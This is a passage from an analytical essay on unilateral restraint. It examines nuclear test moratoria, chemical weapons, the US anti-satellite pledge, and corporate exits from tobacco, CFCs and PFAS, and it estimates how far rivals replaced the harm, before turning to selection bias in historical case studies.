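On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union said it would stop testing nuclear weapons and asked the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished a large series of tests, and the United States was about to begin one in the Pacific. President Dwight Eisenhower went ahead with the Pacific tests. In August, after Western and Soviet experts had agreed on how to detect explosions, he offered to stop for a year once treaty talks opened on 31 October, if the Soviet Union did too. The Soviet Union had by then dropped its own halt when both sides hurried to test before the deadline. After two more Soviet explosions in early November, none of the three powers tested for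 almost three years.

No treaty required the pause, and at the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. On 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would test again. It exploded more than 50 devices in about two months, including the largest bomb ever tested. A series that big takes months to prepare, so the Americans concluded that the Soviets had been preparing for it during the negotiations.

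The breakdown made the next halt harder. When the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped testing on 6 August 1985, many of President Ronald Reagan's officials remembered 1961 and were determined "never to be taken in again", in the words of Jack Matlock, who later became ambassador to Moscow. His memoirs are quoted in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study by Bidgood and Revill (2026) for the UN's disarmament research institute.

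Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing followed Osgood's strategy fairly closely. He announced it in advance, invited the United States to join, and extended it several times. The United States did not join, and carried out more than 20 tests during the 19 months the halt lasted.

American officials doubted that the Soviet Union gave up anything by halting its tests. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had finished their tests and "don't have any more to do". The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to End Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* quotes a newsletter that attributed to NATO the similar view that the Soviet Union had already done the tests it needed for two new missiles, the SS-24 and SS-25. The United States, meanwhile, was modernising its arsenal. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the U.S. Must Test Nuclear Weapons*, a conservative think tank's case against joining the halt, argued that the Soviet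 Union could safely stop testing for a year or two, while the United States still had to test warheads for use against hardened missile silos.

This was a reasonable objection in August 1985, but it became weaker with each extension, as a halt that had at first required little of the Soviet Union became a real sacrifice. By August 1986 Gorbachev was making unusual efforts to justify the halt to his own public and might have been under pressure to resume testing, according to FBIS (1986), the American government's service for monitoring foreign broadcasts. In December Zaykov, Sokolov and colleagues (1986), a group of senior Soviet officials, proposed resuming after the first American test of the new year. The Kremlin then said it could not keep restraining itself at the expense of its own security when the Americans had carried out 24 tests, as *Soviet N-tests to resume* reported.

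Reagan's reasons for refusing, however, had little to do with Soviet sincerity. On 5 December 1985 Gorbachev offered to admit American inspectors if the United States joined the testing halt, and Time reported that the administration suddenly began listening. But on 23 December Reagan signed a directive stating that as long as the United States relied on nuclear weapons, "we will have to conduct nuclear tests", a reason that would have applied even if the Soviets had proved their good faith.

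The halt did some good. Bidgood and Revill credit it with reviving talks about testing, which led to a joint experiment in measuring explosions in 1988 and the ratification of two older test treaties in 1990. They also cite historians who think it softened Western distrust. That is plausible, but Gorbachev was making many other concessions in these years, so it is hard to say how much the halt added.

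### Chemical weapons

The United States stopped making chemical weapons in 1969 but kept a stockpile of roughly 30,000 tons of agent. Full bunkers and public anger over accidents such as the one at Dugway had more to do with the pause than any plan to influence Moscow. The Soviet Union kept making nerve agents, and in the 1970s its chemists began developing new ones, later known as novichoks.

Reagan told Congress in 1982 that resuming production of chemical weapons was essential to the national interest. He wanted binary weapons, which hold two less dangerous chemicals that combine into nerve gas in flight. In 1983 Vice President George Bush twice broke tied Senate votes in favour of production, but the House of Representatives blocked the funding. Congress approved funding in 1985, with conditions that delayed final assembly. In April 1987 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union had stopped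 making chemical weapons, but the US Army still began assembling binary shells that December.

Supporters of the binary programme could argue that the Soviet Union ignored 18 years of American restraint and stopped only when that restraint was about to end. The first claim is hard to dispute, but the second is doubtful. Gorbachev had just gone 19 months without testing nuclear weapons, despite receiving no American concession, so he plainly didn't need a threat to show restraint. The case is also a poor test of Osgood's idea, because nobody in Washington had presented the pause as an invitation to reciprocate, and with 30,000 tons of agent in storage, the United States didn't appear to be giving up much.

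### Eight days in 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical ones (meant for use in battle) from surface ships and attack submarines. He also took bombers off alert and cancelled several missile programmes. He said he would do this whatever the Soviet Union did, and listed steps he hoped it would take too.

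Gorbachev answered on 5 October that the Soviet Union would eliminate its nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for tactical missiles, take tactical weapons off its ships, and take 503 long-range missiles off alert. He did not accept everything on Bush's list, but he added a one-year halt to nuclear tests, which Bush hadn't asked for. In January 1992 Bush and Boris Yeltsin, who led Russia after the Soviet collapse, each announced further cuts.

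Both sides had their own reasons to get rid of these weapons. In August 1991 plotters had held Gorbachev prisoner for three days, and Bush worried about who would control the Soviet arsenal if the country broke up. He also faced a budget deficit of about $200 billion. The navy already wanted nuclear missiles off its surface ships, and Bush's national security adviser privately called one of the cancelled missiles "a terrible program". Many senior Soviet officials doubted that the American offer was genuine, and Gorbachev's circle had to win them over. A Soviet official estimated that the cuts would save 11 billion roubles, which Bidgood and Revill convert to about $263 million at the time.

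The test halt that Gorbachev added lasted longer than his earlier one. It prompted Democrats and Republicans to introduce a bill to stop American tests for a year, which Bush signed in October 1992. Bidgood and Revill wrote in August 2026 that the United States had kept to the halt since.

### The anti-satellite pledge

In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly up from the Earth and destroy their targets by hitting them. Wreckage from such tests can hit other satellites for decades. China's 2007 test created over 3,500 pieces large enough to track, and more than 2,500 were still in orbit 18 years later, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*.

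That December, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution backing the idea by 155 votes to 9, and 37 other countries have made the same pledge. But Russia and China, the rivals that matter here, voted against the resolution and have not made the pledge. Most of the countries that joined had never destroyed a satellite, so the pledge did not require them to stop anything they were doing.

The United States also gave up little. It had last destroyed a satellite with a missile in 2008, and the pledge made official what had been its implicit policy since then, according to SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022). It also has missile-defence interceptors as a fallback. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) explains that these use nearly the same technology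 as anti-satellite missiles, and that a satellite on a predictable path can be an easier target than a missile. A country that keeps developing interceptors therefore keeps much of its ability to attack satellites.

By late 2026 the competition had moved to weapons that the pledge doesn't cover. In September the United States admitted for the first time, through Air Force Secretary Troy Meink, that it had weapons in orbit (Arms Control Association, *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons*, 2026). At the start of December the Pentagon confirmed that China had recently tested a space-based weapon (Scripps News, *Pentagon says China recently tested a space weapon*, 2026). Any president can still drop the pledge. The Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome*, named after the American plan for missile interceptors in orbit, notes that in July the United States gave the UN seven proposals for responsible behaviour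 in space and left the pledge out.

A few years without a destructive anti-satellite test would be weak evidence that Russia and China are refraining without having promised to, as supporters of the US pledge might hope. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) counts 16 such tests since 1968, or about one every three and a half years. At that rate, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance of seeing none between the pledge and the end of 2026, even if the pledge had influenced nobody.

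### What made the difference

Gorbachev's two test halts offer the clearest comparison, because the same leader gave up the same thing both times. The United States refused to follow the first halt in 1985 but followed the second within a year. By then it had largely finished the military build-up that Reagan had wanted to protect, and the Soviet Union had ceased to exist. Rivals seem to follow when they already want to stop, or at least no longer badly want to continue. In 1958, too, both sides had just finished large series of tests and faced public alarm about radioactive fallout.

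Russia and China have less reason to want a ban on anti-satellite tests. They say they want a treaty against putting weapons in orbit, which would restrict American missile defence. The United States prefers voluntary rules about behaviour, which would restrict the kind of tests Russia and China have carried out. According to the Lowy Institute's article, each side offers a binding rule only where it gives up little that it values.

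Being able to verify a rival's compliance mattered less than one might expect. Anyone with a radar can track the debris from a destroyed satellite, and the State Department stressed that many parties could verify the American pledge, but Russia and China did not follow. American scientists were monitoring at the main Soviet test site by the end of the 1985–87 halt. NZPA-AP's *Soviets to resume N-testing* reports that the Soviets told them to switch off their equipment shortly before testing began again. In 1991, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could inspect the other's stores of tactical warheads, yet both made large cuts. Verification probably matters more when a cheating rival could do serious damage. Bush and Gorbachev each kept thousands of long-range nuclear weapons, so a few hidden artillery shells wouldn't have changed much.

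Steps that are hard to reverse ought to be more persuasive, and Bidgood and Revill recommend them to governments that want rivals to respond. The 1991 cuts fit this advice, since rebuilding the dismantled weapons and cancelled programmes would have taken years. A nuclear test halt can end in weeks, as the Soviet Union showed in 1961, but that halt had still drawn a response that lasted almost three years. An easily reversed step can evidently last if neither side wants to end it first. India and Pakistan have each kept to a voluntary test halt since 1998, through repeated crises and without a treaty.

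States have sometimes reciprocated a rival's restraint because of domestic politics, even when their leaders didn't want to. In 1985 Congress barred American weapons tests against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union refrained from them, and the next year Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the ban. The American halt to nuclear testing in 1992 also began with members of Congress. A government that stops first may therefore be trying to persuade the rival's legislature and voters as much as its leader. The United States could not appeal to the Soviet legislature in this way in the 1970s, because that body approved whatever the Communist Party had decided.

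Bidgood and Revill add that how a halt is announced may matter. Gorbachev wrote to Reagan only a day before going public in 1985, which made the halt look like propaganda. Bush had an American diplomat brief Gorbachev and then telephoned him before the broadcast, but gave him only a few hours' notice, less than Reagan had received. The personal contact may have helped, but the trust already between the two men probably mattered more.

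### Were the successes really bargains?

If rivals follow only when they already want to stop, someone who believes in race logic can object that the successes were unsigned bargains, not unilateral restraint. Eisenhower's 1958 offer depended on Soviet restraint and on the opening of talks. In 1991 Bush told Gorbachev what he hoped to get in return, two months after they had signed a major treaty on long-range weapons. The National Security Archive (2016), which publishes declassified documents, says that Bush's initiatives took up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier.

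The objection is largely right about 1958. The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing alone in March, but the United States kept testing and the Soviet Union resumed. The long pause began only after Eisenhower set a condition and a date.

It is less convincing about 1991. Bush was prepared to make the American cuts without any Soviet response, and Gorbachev had promised him none. In a bargain, each side can withhold its part until the other performs, and Bush gave that up. He could take that risk because he wanted most of the cuts for their own sake and would have had a huge nuclear arsenal left even if the Soviet Union had kept all its weapons.

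Even if the outcome was a bargain, it contradicts race logic, which assumes that rivals will continue whatever this actor does. A rival that is waiting for an acceptable offer may stop if it gets one. In September 1991 Soviet officials had an economic crisis and little use for nuclear artillery, but they didn't announce these cuts until eight days after Bush announced his. Before that, an American general could have cited thousands of Soviet tactical weapons as proof that the Soviets had no intention of giving them up.

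## Why have firms left profitable but dangerous businesses, and who took their customers?

A company that leaves a dangerous business usually learns within months how its rivals will respond, because its customers can go elsewhere, while a government that ends a dangerous program may wait years to find out. Researchers can also use sales records to estimate how much of the harm rivals went on to cause, which they cannot do for the Soviet anthrax program.

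The American pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling tobacco in 2014. The chemical company DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making gases that destroy the ozone layer. The manufacturer 3M has twice decided to give up long-lasting chemicals that build up in people's blood. Each company was leaving a profitable business, and each had competitors who could have taken its customers.

### What CVS gave up

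When CVS announced in February 2014 that it would stop selling tobacco, it expected to lose about $2 billion a year in sales to "the tobacco shopper" and 17 cents of profit per share, according to Chain Store Age. Those losses were about 1.6% of its 2013 revenue of $126.8 billion and 4% of its adjusted earnings. CVS did not lower its profit forecasts, and its revenue rose to $139.4 billion in 2014 (CVS Health, 2015).

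The loss was easier to see in CVS's front-of-store sales, which included everything except prescriptions. These sales fell by 7.2% at established stores in the last quarter of 2014, and CVS calculated that their growth rate would have been about eight percentage points higher without the effect of tobacco. Smokers who came in for cigarettes had also been buying other things. The marketing researchers Ali Goli and Pradeep Chintagunta found that dropping tobacco reduces a pharmacy's sales of other products by about 4%, according to INFORMS's *Banning Unhealthy Products in Plea for Public Health Has Financial Downfalls* (2021). Some nonsmokers came more often, but not enough to make up for the loss in the short term.

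CVS had a business reason to accept this. It was becoming a health care company, and most of its growth came from managing prescription plans for employers and insurers. These clients pay for smokers' treatment, so a supplier that sold cigarettes was an awkward choice. Larry Merlo, the chief executive, said that leaving tobacco aligned the company better "with patients, payors, and providers". Fox Business' *5 Things CVS Health's Management Wants You to Know* reports that the head of the prescription business spoke of a "halo effect" among clients, but nobody has shown how many contracts CVS gained from it.

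CVS's main rivals kept selling tobacco after it stopped. Walgreens had annual sales of $72 billion and Rite Aid about $25.5 billion, so neither could absorb the loss of tobacco sales as easily as CVS, according to The Washington Times (2014). A year after CVS stopped, 79% of American pharmacies still sold tobacco, according to the anti-smoking group Truth Initiative. Wahba (2019) explains in *Why Can't Drugstores Quit Cigarettes?* that the cigarette business was shrinking by then, but Walgreens and Rite Aid badly needed the customers who came in for cigarettes.

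Walgreens stopped selling e-cigarettes in 2019, but in early 2026 it decided to bring them back in about 6,000 shops, according to TCPRC's *Walgreens Resumes Selling Vapes* (2026). A private equity firm had recently bought the company. An exit that rests only on managers' judgement can end when a company gets new owners.

### How many smokers simply went elsewhere?

Merlo said CVS had lost its tobacco sales mainly to convenience stores and petrol stations, not to other pharmacies. Some sales may have disappeared altogether. Surveys have found smokers make 11% to 30% of their cigarette purchases on impulse, and a smoker who collects a prescription from a shop without cigarettes may not make a second stop to buy them.

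*Impact of CVS Pharmacy's Discontinuance of Tobacco Sales on Cigarette Purchasing (2012–2014)* (Polinski, Howell and colleagues, 2017) is the main study of the effect and uses two sets of data. CVS employed all the researchers at the time, paid for the study and approved the article.

The first came from a panel of households that scanned everything they bought. Of 8,952 households that bought cigarettes in the summer of 2014, 185 bought them only at CVS. Over the following year, 31% of the CVS-only households went at least six months without buying cigarettes, compared with 19% of households that never used CVS. After adjusting for income, earlier purchases and other differences, Polinski and colleagues found that the CVS-only households were 38% more likely to stop buying cigarettes. Because there were so few CVS-only households, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 81%.

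The second set of data covered statewide cigarette sales. The researchers compared 13 states where CVS had a market share of at least 15% with the three that had no CVS stores, Colorado, Oregon and Washington. In the eight months after CVS stopped selling cigarettes, monthly purchases per smoker in the 13 states fell relative to the other three, and the gap widened by 0.14 packs each month. By the eighth month the difference was about 1.1 packs per smoker, and over the whole period it added up to about five. The researchers estimated the total reduction at 95 million packs, or 1% of sales.

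CVS estimated that it had held 1.5–2% of the American tobacco market, according to Fox News. If 1% of the market's sales disappeared, rivals took over between a third and a half of what CVS had sold. The replacement rate, meaning the harm that rivals add as a share of the harm that the departing firm avoids, would then be 0.33 to 0.5. Sales are a good measure of harm in this case because cigarettes do the same damage wherever people buy them.

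The 1% figure is inconsistent with national sales. If 95 million packs were 1% of sales, smokers in the 13 states would have bought 9.5 billion packs in eight months, but sales figures that Wahba quotes imply that the whole country bought only about 9 billion. The 13 states have about two-fifths of the American population, so 95 million packs would be closer to 2.5% of their sales. That is more than CVS's share of the national market. CVS had a larger share in these states than elsewhere, but the figure still implies that hardly any of its customers bought their cigarettes from another seller.

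The household panel data suggest the opposite. Households that already bought cigarettes elsewhere as well as at CVS bought about three-quarters of the cigarettes that the panel got from CVS, and they were no more likely to stop buying cigarettes than households that had never shopped there. Households that bought cigarettes only at CVS were mostly light buyers, and 69% had bought them in just one of the three summer months.

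In a separate comparison with the previous year, Polinski and colleagues found that the share of CVS-only households that stopped buying cigarettes rose by 10 percentage points, or by 20 among those that had bought at least three packs. Applied to a quarter of CVS's cigarettes, these increases imply that about 3–5% of its cigarette sales disappeared. These calculations are rough, but they show that the study's two analyses give very different results.

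| Evidence | Share of CVS's cigarette sales that disappeared | Implied replacement rate |
|---|---|---|
| State sales, using the reported 1% | 50–67% | 0.33–0.5 |
| State sales, using the reported 95 million packs | Nearly all, or more | About 0, or negative |
| Household panel | 3–5% | 0.95–0.97 |

The household estimate leaves out people who smoked less without quitting, so it is probably somewhat too high. But even if every CVS-only household had quit, the replacement rate would still have been about 0.74, unless other CVS customers cut down. The state estimates have a worse problem, because CVS removed cigarettes from its shelves in a single day, yet sales in the 13 states showed no sudden drop, only a slowly widening gap with sales in three western states. Gradual quitting could explain the gap, but so could any other difference that developed between the two groups of states.

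Researchers without ties to CVS have mostly found small effects. Phillips, Ahern and colleagues (2022), in *Cigarettes smoked among daily and non-daily smokers following CVS Health's tobacco-free pharmacy*, found no significant change among 10,759 daily smokers, who smoked over 90% of the cigarettes in the sample. Among occasional smokers, consumption on the days they smoked fell by about 29% in the cities where CVS was strongest, relative to cities without CVS. This fits with impulse buying, since occasional smokers are more likely to buy because they see a display.

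Researchers at the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found in *Tobacco-Free Pharmacies and U.S. Adult Smoking Behavior* (2020) that attempts to quit rose by about 2% in counties with many CVS stores, compared with counties that had none. But people were no more likely to move from daily to occasional smoking. Goli and Chintagunta followed smokers who had shopped at an unnamed chain, evidently CVS, that stopped selling tobacco in September 2014. These smokers made fewer trips to buy cigarettes but bought more each time. According to the text of Online Appendix B to their study, the larger purchases fully made up for the missing trips, but according to a caption there, they did so partly.

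A replacement rate of 0.9 or more therefore looks much more likely than 0.5. Even a rate that high may not support race logic, because CVS gave up so little. Polinski and colleagues cite estimates that smoking costs the United States $289 billion a year in medical bills and lost productivity. If CVS's 1.5–2% of cigarette sales caused a matching share of this, its cigarettes did $4.3–5.8 billion of harm a year. CVS expected to lose 17 cents per share, or about $200 million. Under the rule for adding up the effects of stopping, and ignoring any influence on rivals, the exit did more good than it cost CVS if the replacement rate was below about 0.95.

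The rate in the household panel is almost exactly that. The calculation is crude, because this year's medical bills come largely from cigarettes smoked decades ago. It also counts the 480,000 American deaths from smoking each year only as lost productivity, so a fuller calculation would favour the exit more strongly. A company can be right to stop an activity that does over twenty times as much harm as it brings in profit, even if competitors take nineteen out of twenty of its sales.

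### Johnson Wax and the spray can

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. DuPont, which sold them as Freon, had over half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light.

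The following year, DuPont officials pledged to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment, according to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997). The pledge left DuPont to decide which research was credible. Meanwhile, the company asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for better evidence and warned that 200,000 American jobs depended on CFCs.

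In 1975 DuPont's customers began to abandon CFCs. Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would phase them out of its spray cans. Other consumer-goods companies followed, putting as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Federal agencies then proposed to end all nonessential use of CFCs in aerosols.

Johnson Wax's competitors also stopped using CFCs, whereas CVS's competitors kept selling cigarettes. Johnson Wax's competitors may have been responding more to the same worried shoppers than to Johnson Wax. New York State required companies to label aerosols that contained CFCs, so shoppers could avoid them. Companies could also easily replace the CFCs in spray cans with chlorine-free propellants, while Rite Aid had no comparable substitute for cigarettes.

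American CFC producers did worse after the United States banned CFCs in aerosols. European manufacturers such as ICI went on selling CFCs for aerosols because their governments rejected the American approach. Maxwell and Briscoe give an estimate that DuPont and other American manufacturers lost 20% of the global market because of the ban.

The fall in the American share of CFC sales doesn't prove the race-logic claim that stopping alone hands the market to foreigners, because a producer can lose market share without anyone replacing its sales. Suppose American and foreign factories each sell 50 units, and American spray-can makers then stop buying 20 units from the American factories. The American share falls from 50% to 37.5%, although foreign factories haven't sold any more. CFCs were expensive to ship relative to their price, so producers sold mainly to customers nearby. European companies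 kept their own aerosol customers, but there is little sign that they took over the American ones, who no longer wanted CFCs from anyone.

The replacement rate for American aerosols was therefore probably low, but the ban protected the ozone layer less than that rate suggests. By the mid-1980s, growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the earlier fall. Spare capacity at American factories after the ban kept the real price of CFCs flat for over a decade. Cheap CFCs may have encouraged some of the new uses, in which case the same companies replaced part of their lost aerosol sales by selling to other customers.

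### Why DuPont changed its mind

When the Environmental Protection Agency proposed wider limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1980, DuPont helped to organise an industry alliance to fight them. The pressure then eased because National Academy of Sciences reports lowered the predicted loss of ozone to 2–4%, from estimates several times higher, and the Reagan administration had little interest in more regulation. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes because customers wouldn't pay more for them while CFCs were available.

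In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next summer two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, calculated that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested. Senior managers agreed that production should not rise further, and in September 1986 DuPont publicly supported international limits. A year later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production by 2000.

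DuPont still said that the science justified a limit, not an immediate cut. In March 1988, an expert panel that included McFarland found that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

DuPont officials said they decided to phase out CFCs because of the science. One told Congress that, in the week of the decision, nobody had discussed the financial effect "one time that week". Maxwell and Briscoe think 1986 matters more, because DuPont had already moved towards substitutes by then and its managers understood the commercial side very well.

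CFCs earned thin margins. DuPont had to give large customers big discounts, and cost-cutting hadn't restored the profits it lost after the aerosol ban. The substitutes would sell for 5 to 10 times the price, and they required difficult chemistry and hundreds of millions of dollars in investment, which would keep most small producers out. Buyers could afford the substitutes because the gas was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, but they would pay the higher price only if governments took the cheaper product off the market. Steed and the head of the industry alliance also expected strict American regulation whatever DuPont did. An international limit would at least apply to DuPont's European competitors too, and DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol only after American officials assured it that those competitors would gain no advantage.

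This is strong evidence that DuPont expected to profit, but weaker evidence that profit was its only motive, because the same facts about price had existed for years. DuPont scientists had identified substitutes by the late 1970s, and the company could have lobbied for a ban then. In 1985 and 1986, the science and the public's reaction to it changed, which made a ban politically possible. Maxwell and Briscoe accept this, and argue that the treaty needed the science, the politics and the prospect of profit together.

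The profits were also far from safe in 1988. DuPont said that substitutes for the main uses were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. One promising solvent had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. If the leading refrigerant had failed too, DuPont could have lost the market to companies in Japan and elsewhere that were developing their own substitutes.

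Some of the expected profits never arrived. Electronics companies, among DuPont's most profitable customers, switched to cleaning circuit boards with water or redesigned them to need no cleaning. Congress put a windfall tax on CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes. In refrigeration and air conditioning, however, DuPont planned to keep its customers by selling them new products. The most important was HFC-134a, which does not deplete the ozone layer but is a more potent greenhouse gas than carbon dioxide, so DuPont's exit from CFCs replaced part of the harm with another kind.

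Little of DuPont's withdrawal from CFCs was unilateral enough to count as a counterexample to race logic. In 1986 DuPont was asking for limits on everybody. Its 1988 phase-out announcement went further than the Montreal Protocol required, but the protocol already stopped rivals from expanding to fill the gap. DuPont also had reason to think its rivals would leave anyway. Its vice-president for external affairs argued that if DuPont didn't announce a phase-out, another producer would do it first and take the credit. ICI said the announcement was far from a major change. In 1991, after governments had agreed to end CFC production by 2000, DuPont brought its own date forward to 1996.

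### 3M leaves twice

When 3M withdrew from a dangerous business, DuPont was the company that took over. From the mid-twentieth century, 3M made PFOS, which repels both oil and water and was used in Scotchgard fabric protector, food packaging and firefighting foam. PFOS barely breaks down in nature, and by the late 1990s 3M had found it in the blood of people across the United States who had never worked with it.

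In May 2000, 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS and closely related chemicals, which brought in about 2% of its nearly $16 billion in sales. The company presented the decision as its own, but EPA officials said they had pressed it to act. 3M could also keep selling Scotchgard by reformulating it with a similar chemical that leaves the human body much faster.

Chinese manufacturers took over some of the production, increasing their output of PFOS chemicals from under 50 tonnes in 2004 to more than 200 tonnes in 2006 and exporting part of it. But 3M had been making roughly 3,500 tonnes a year, so the increase replaced only about 5% of that by weight. The average concentration of PFOS in Americans' blood fell by more than 80% over the next two decades. For this one chemical, the exit of a dominant producer worked very well, helped after 2009 by an international treaty that restricted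 PFOS.

The replacement rate is higher if it includes other chemicals that did the same job. 3M had also supplied DuPont with PFOA, a related chemical used to make Teflon. When 3M stopped, DuPont began making PFOA itself at a new plant in North Carolina. Other companies sold stain repellents with a different chemistry, some of which break down into PFOA. Counting only PFOS therefore makes rivals look more restrained than they were. The same mistake can occur when a company gives up one version of a harmful product and its customers will accept another that does the same job.

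3M went on making other members of the same family, known as PFAS, for another two decades. In December 2022 it announced that it would stop making all of them by the end of 2025, citing tightening regulation as one reason. PFAS brought in about $1.3 billion a year, roughly 4% of 3M's sales, at a healthy margin. By the time of the announcement, 3M faced thousands of lawsuits over contaminated drinking water, and six months later it agreed to pay American water suppliers more than $10 billion. The profit it gave up was small compared with these liabilities.

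During 2025 3M said it was on schedule to meet its deadline, but this was the company's own forecast and does not prove that the last production line closed on time. The promise covered only manufacturing. 3M expected to keep buying some parts that contain PFAS, such as batteries, circuit boards and seals, from other companies.

Competitors such as Chemours, which inherited DuPont's fluorine business, and Daikin of Japan are still free to supply many of 3M's old customers. It is too early to measure how much of 3M's business they have taken over, but the share could easily be higher than it was for PFOS. Chip factories and makers of industrial seals often have no good alternative to PFAS, so they are likely to buy the same kind of material from another supplier.

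### Is a profitable exit restraint?

A sceptic can say that none of these companies restrained itself. DuPont replaced a poor business with a better one, 3M wanted to escape lawsuits, and CVS gave up cigarette sales to improve its reputation. On this view, the cases only confirm the accepted view that companies stop when stopping is profitable.

The charge is mostly fair to DuPont and 3M but less fair to CVS. No rule or lawsuit forced CVS to stop selling tobacco, and it expected to lose money by doing so. Goli and Chintagunta's results suggest that it did at first. But CVS also hoped to gain as a health care company, it risked only 4% of its earnings, and like the other companies, it kept its main business.

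Race logic is the claim that whoever stops alone loses by it and prevents nothing. A company that leaves and does well contradicts the first part, and the fall in PFOS contradicts the second. This is true even if the companies left for selfish reasons, because the claim is about consequences. It made no difference to the people protected by the ozone layer whether DuPont's managers were thinking of them or of the price of refrigerant.

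Motive matters more for predicting when a company will stop. DuPont pledged in 1975 to stop making CFCs if they were proven dangerous. It acted on the pledge thirteen years later, after the evidence had strengthened and a better business had appeared. If CFCs had still been as profitable as they were before the aerosol ban, DuPont might well have kept asking for more evidence. Such a pledge gives little assurance when the company profiting from the product also decides whether the danger has been proven.

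The replacement rates differ for reasons that have little to do with why the firms left. Shops near CVS stores already sold cigarettes and needed no new equipment to sell more. A competitor that wanted to replace 3M's PFOS needed a chemical plant, and regulators were already looking at the product, while DuPont's rivals faced a treaty. Leaving a market therefore prevents the most harm when the company was a large producer, newcomers need years to build capacity, and customers can use something safer.

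Outsiders can make a firm leave a dangerous business sooner. Johnson Wax had less to lose by dropping CFCs because shoppers were refusing spray cans that contained them, and water suppliers made it expensive for 3M to keep making PFAS. Each group changed the company's interests, so it didn't have to persuade the company to act against them. The shoppers also changed the interests of Johnson Wax's competitors.

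## How far can the historical record of restraint be trusted?

Nixon, Berg and CVS are well-known examples of restraint because they stopped. Books that discuss them seldom include the governments, laboratories and firms that faced similar choices and carried on. This makes it hard to tell which of the things Nixon, Berg and CVS had in common led them to stop.

Social scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by the outcome one wants to explain. For example, Geddes (1990) notes in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* that scholars who wanted to explain rapid economic growth often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had kept tight control of their workers, so many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow.

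Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on how tightly they controlled unions and strikes, then compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. In seven East Asian countries, labor repression accounted statistically for 56% of the variation in growth. In developing countries as a whole, it accounted for only 7%, and growth was slightly slower where repression was greater.

Geddes also warns against ending a history at a convenient moment. The economist Albert Hirschman studied Chilean inflation up to 1961, when it had been low for two years, and suggested that the country was learning to control it. Later figures did not support this. Anyone writing in July 1961 about the pause in nuclear testing could have made the same mistake, because the Soviet Union resumed testing that September. The American anti-satellite pledge still stands, so it is too early to count it as a lasting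 halt.

Case studies chosen by outcome are still useful. Geddes thinks they are ideal for working out how something happened and for suggesting causes, which researchers must then test on other cases. They can also explain differences among the chosen cases. Comparing Gorbachev's two test halts, for example, may show why rivals follow, but it can't show why leaders stop. These two questions are easy to confuse, and *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, says debates on the subject are held up by misunderstandings about the dependent variable.

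### What the record leaves out

Survivorship bias makes stopping look more successful than it is. Suppose states and firms make 100 halts, of which 30 last and 70 fail because the actor abandons the halt or a rival overtakes the actor. If historians record 80% of the lasting halts but only 20% of the failures, they know of 24 lasting halts and 14 failures. Halts then appear to last 63% of the time, when the true figure is 30%.

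The record can also make stopping look rarer than it is, because a technology that nobody builds leaves few traces. Suppose people are tempted to build 100 technologies, drop 40 and build the other 60. If historians record 10% of the dropped technologies and 90% of the built ones, they know of 4 that were dropped and 54 that were built. Judging from those records, people would seem to drop about 7% of tempting technologies instead of 40%.

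These errors don't cancel, because forgotten failures distort how often a halt lasts and forgotten technologies distort how often anybody stops. Multiplying the two rates to find how often a tempted actor stops for good doesn't remove the errors. In these examples, 40% of tempted actors stop and 30% of those halts last, so 12% stop for good. The record gives rates of 7% and 63%, which put the figure at about 4%.

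The size of each error depends on how much more likely one outcome is to enter the record than the other. In the first example, historians are four times as likely to record a lasting halt as a failed one. If they were only twice as likely, the same record of 24 successes and 14 failures would mean that 46% of halts last. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

Biases in the historical record probably differ between fields. In Verfassungsblog, Maas argues that people readily remember the failures of arms control, and the Soviet germ programme is certainly more famous than Britain's quiet exit from biological weapons. Survivorship bias may therefore be weak or even reversed for weapons. It is probably stronger for companies, since a pharmacy chain that resumes selling e-cigarettes gets less news coverage than a country that breaks a treaty.

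### Technologies nobody built

Maas has tried to recover the missing cases and reports a list of about 160 possible cases of technological delay, restraint or abandonment, though many still need much more analysis. They include the physicist Edward Teller's plans for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and "death dust", a radiological weapon that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned. Maas thinks even a long list may be too short, because it can include only documented cases.

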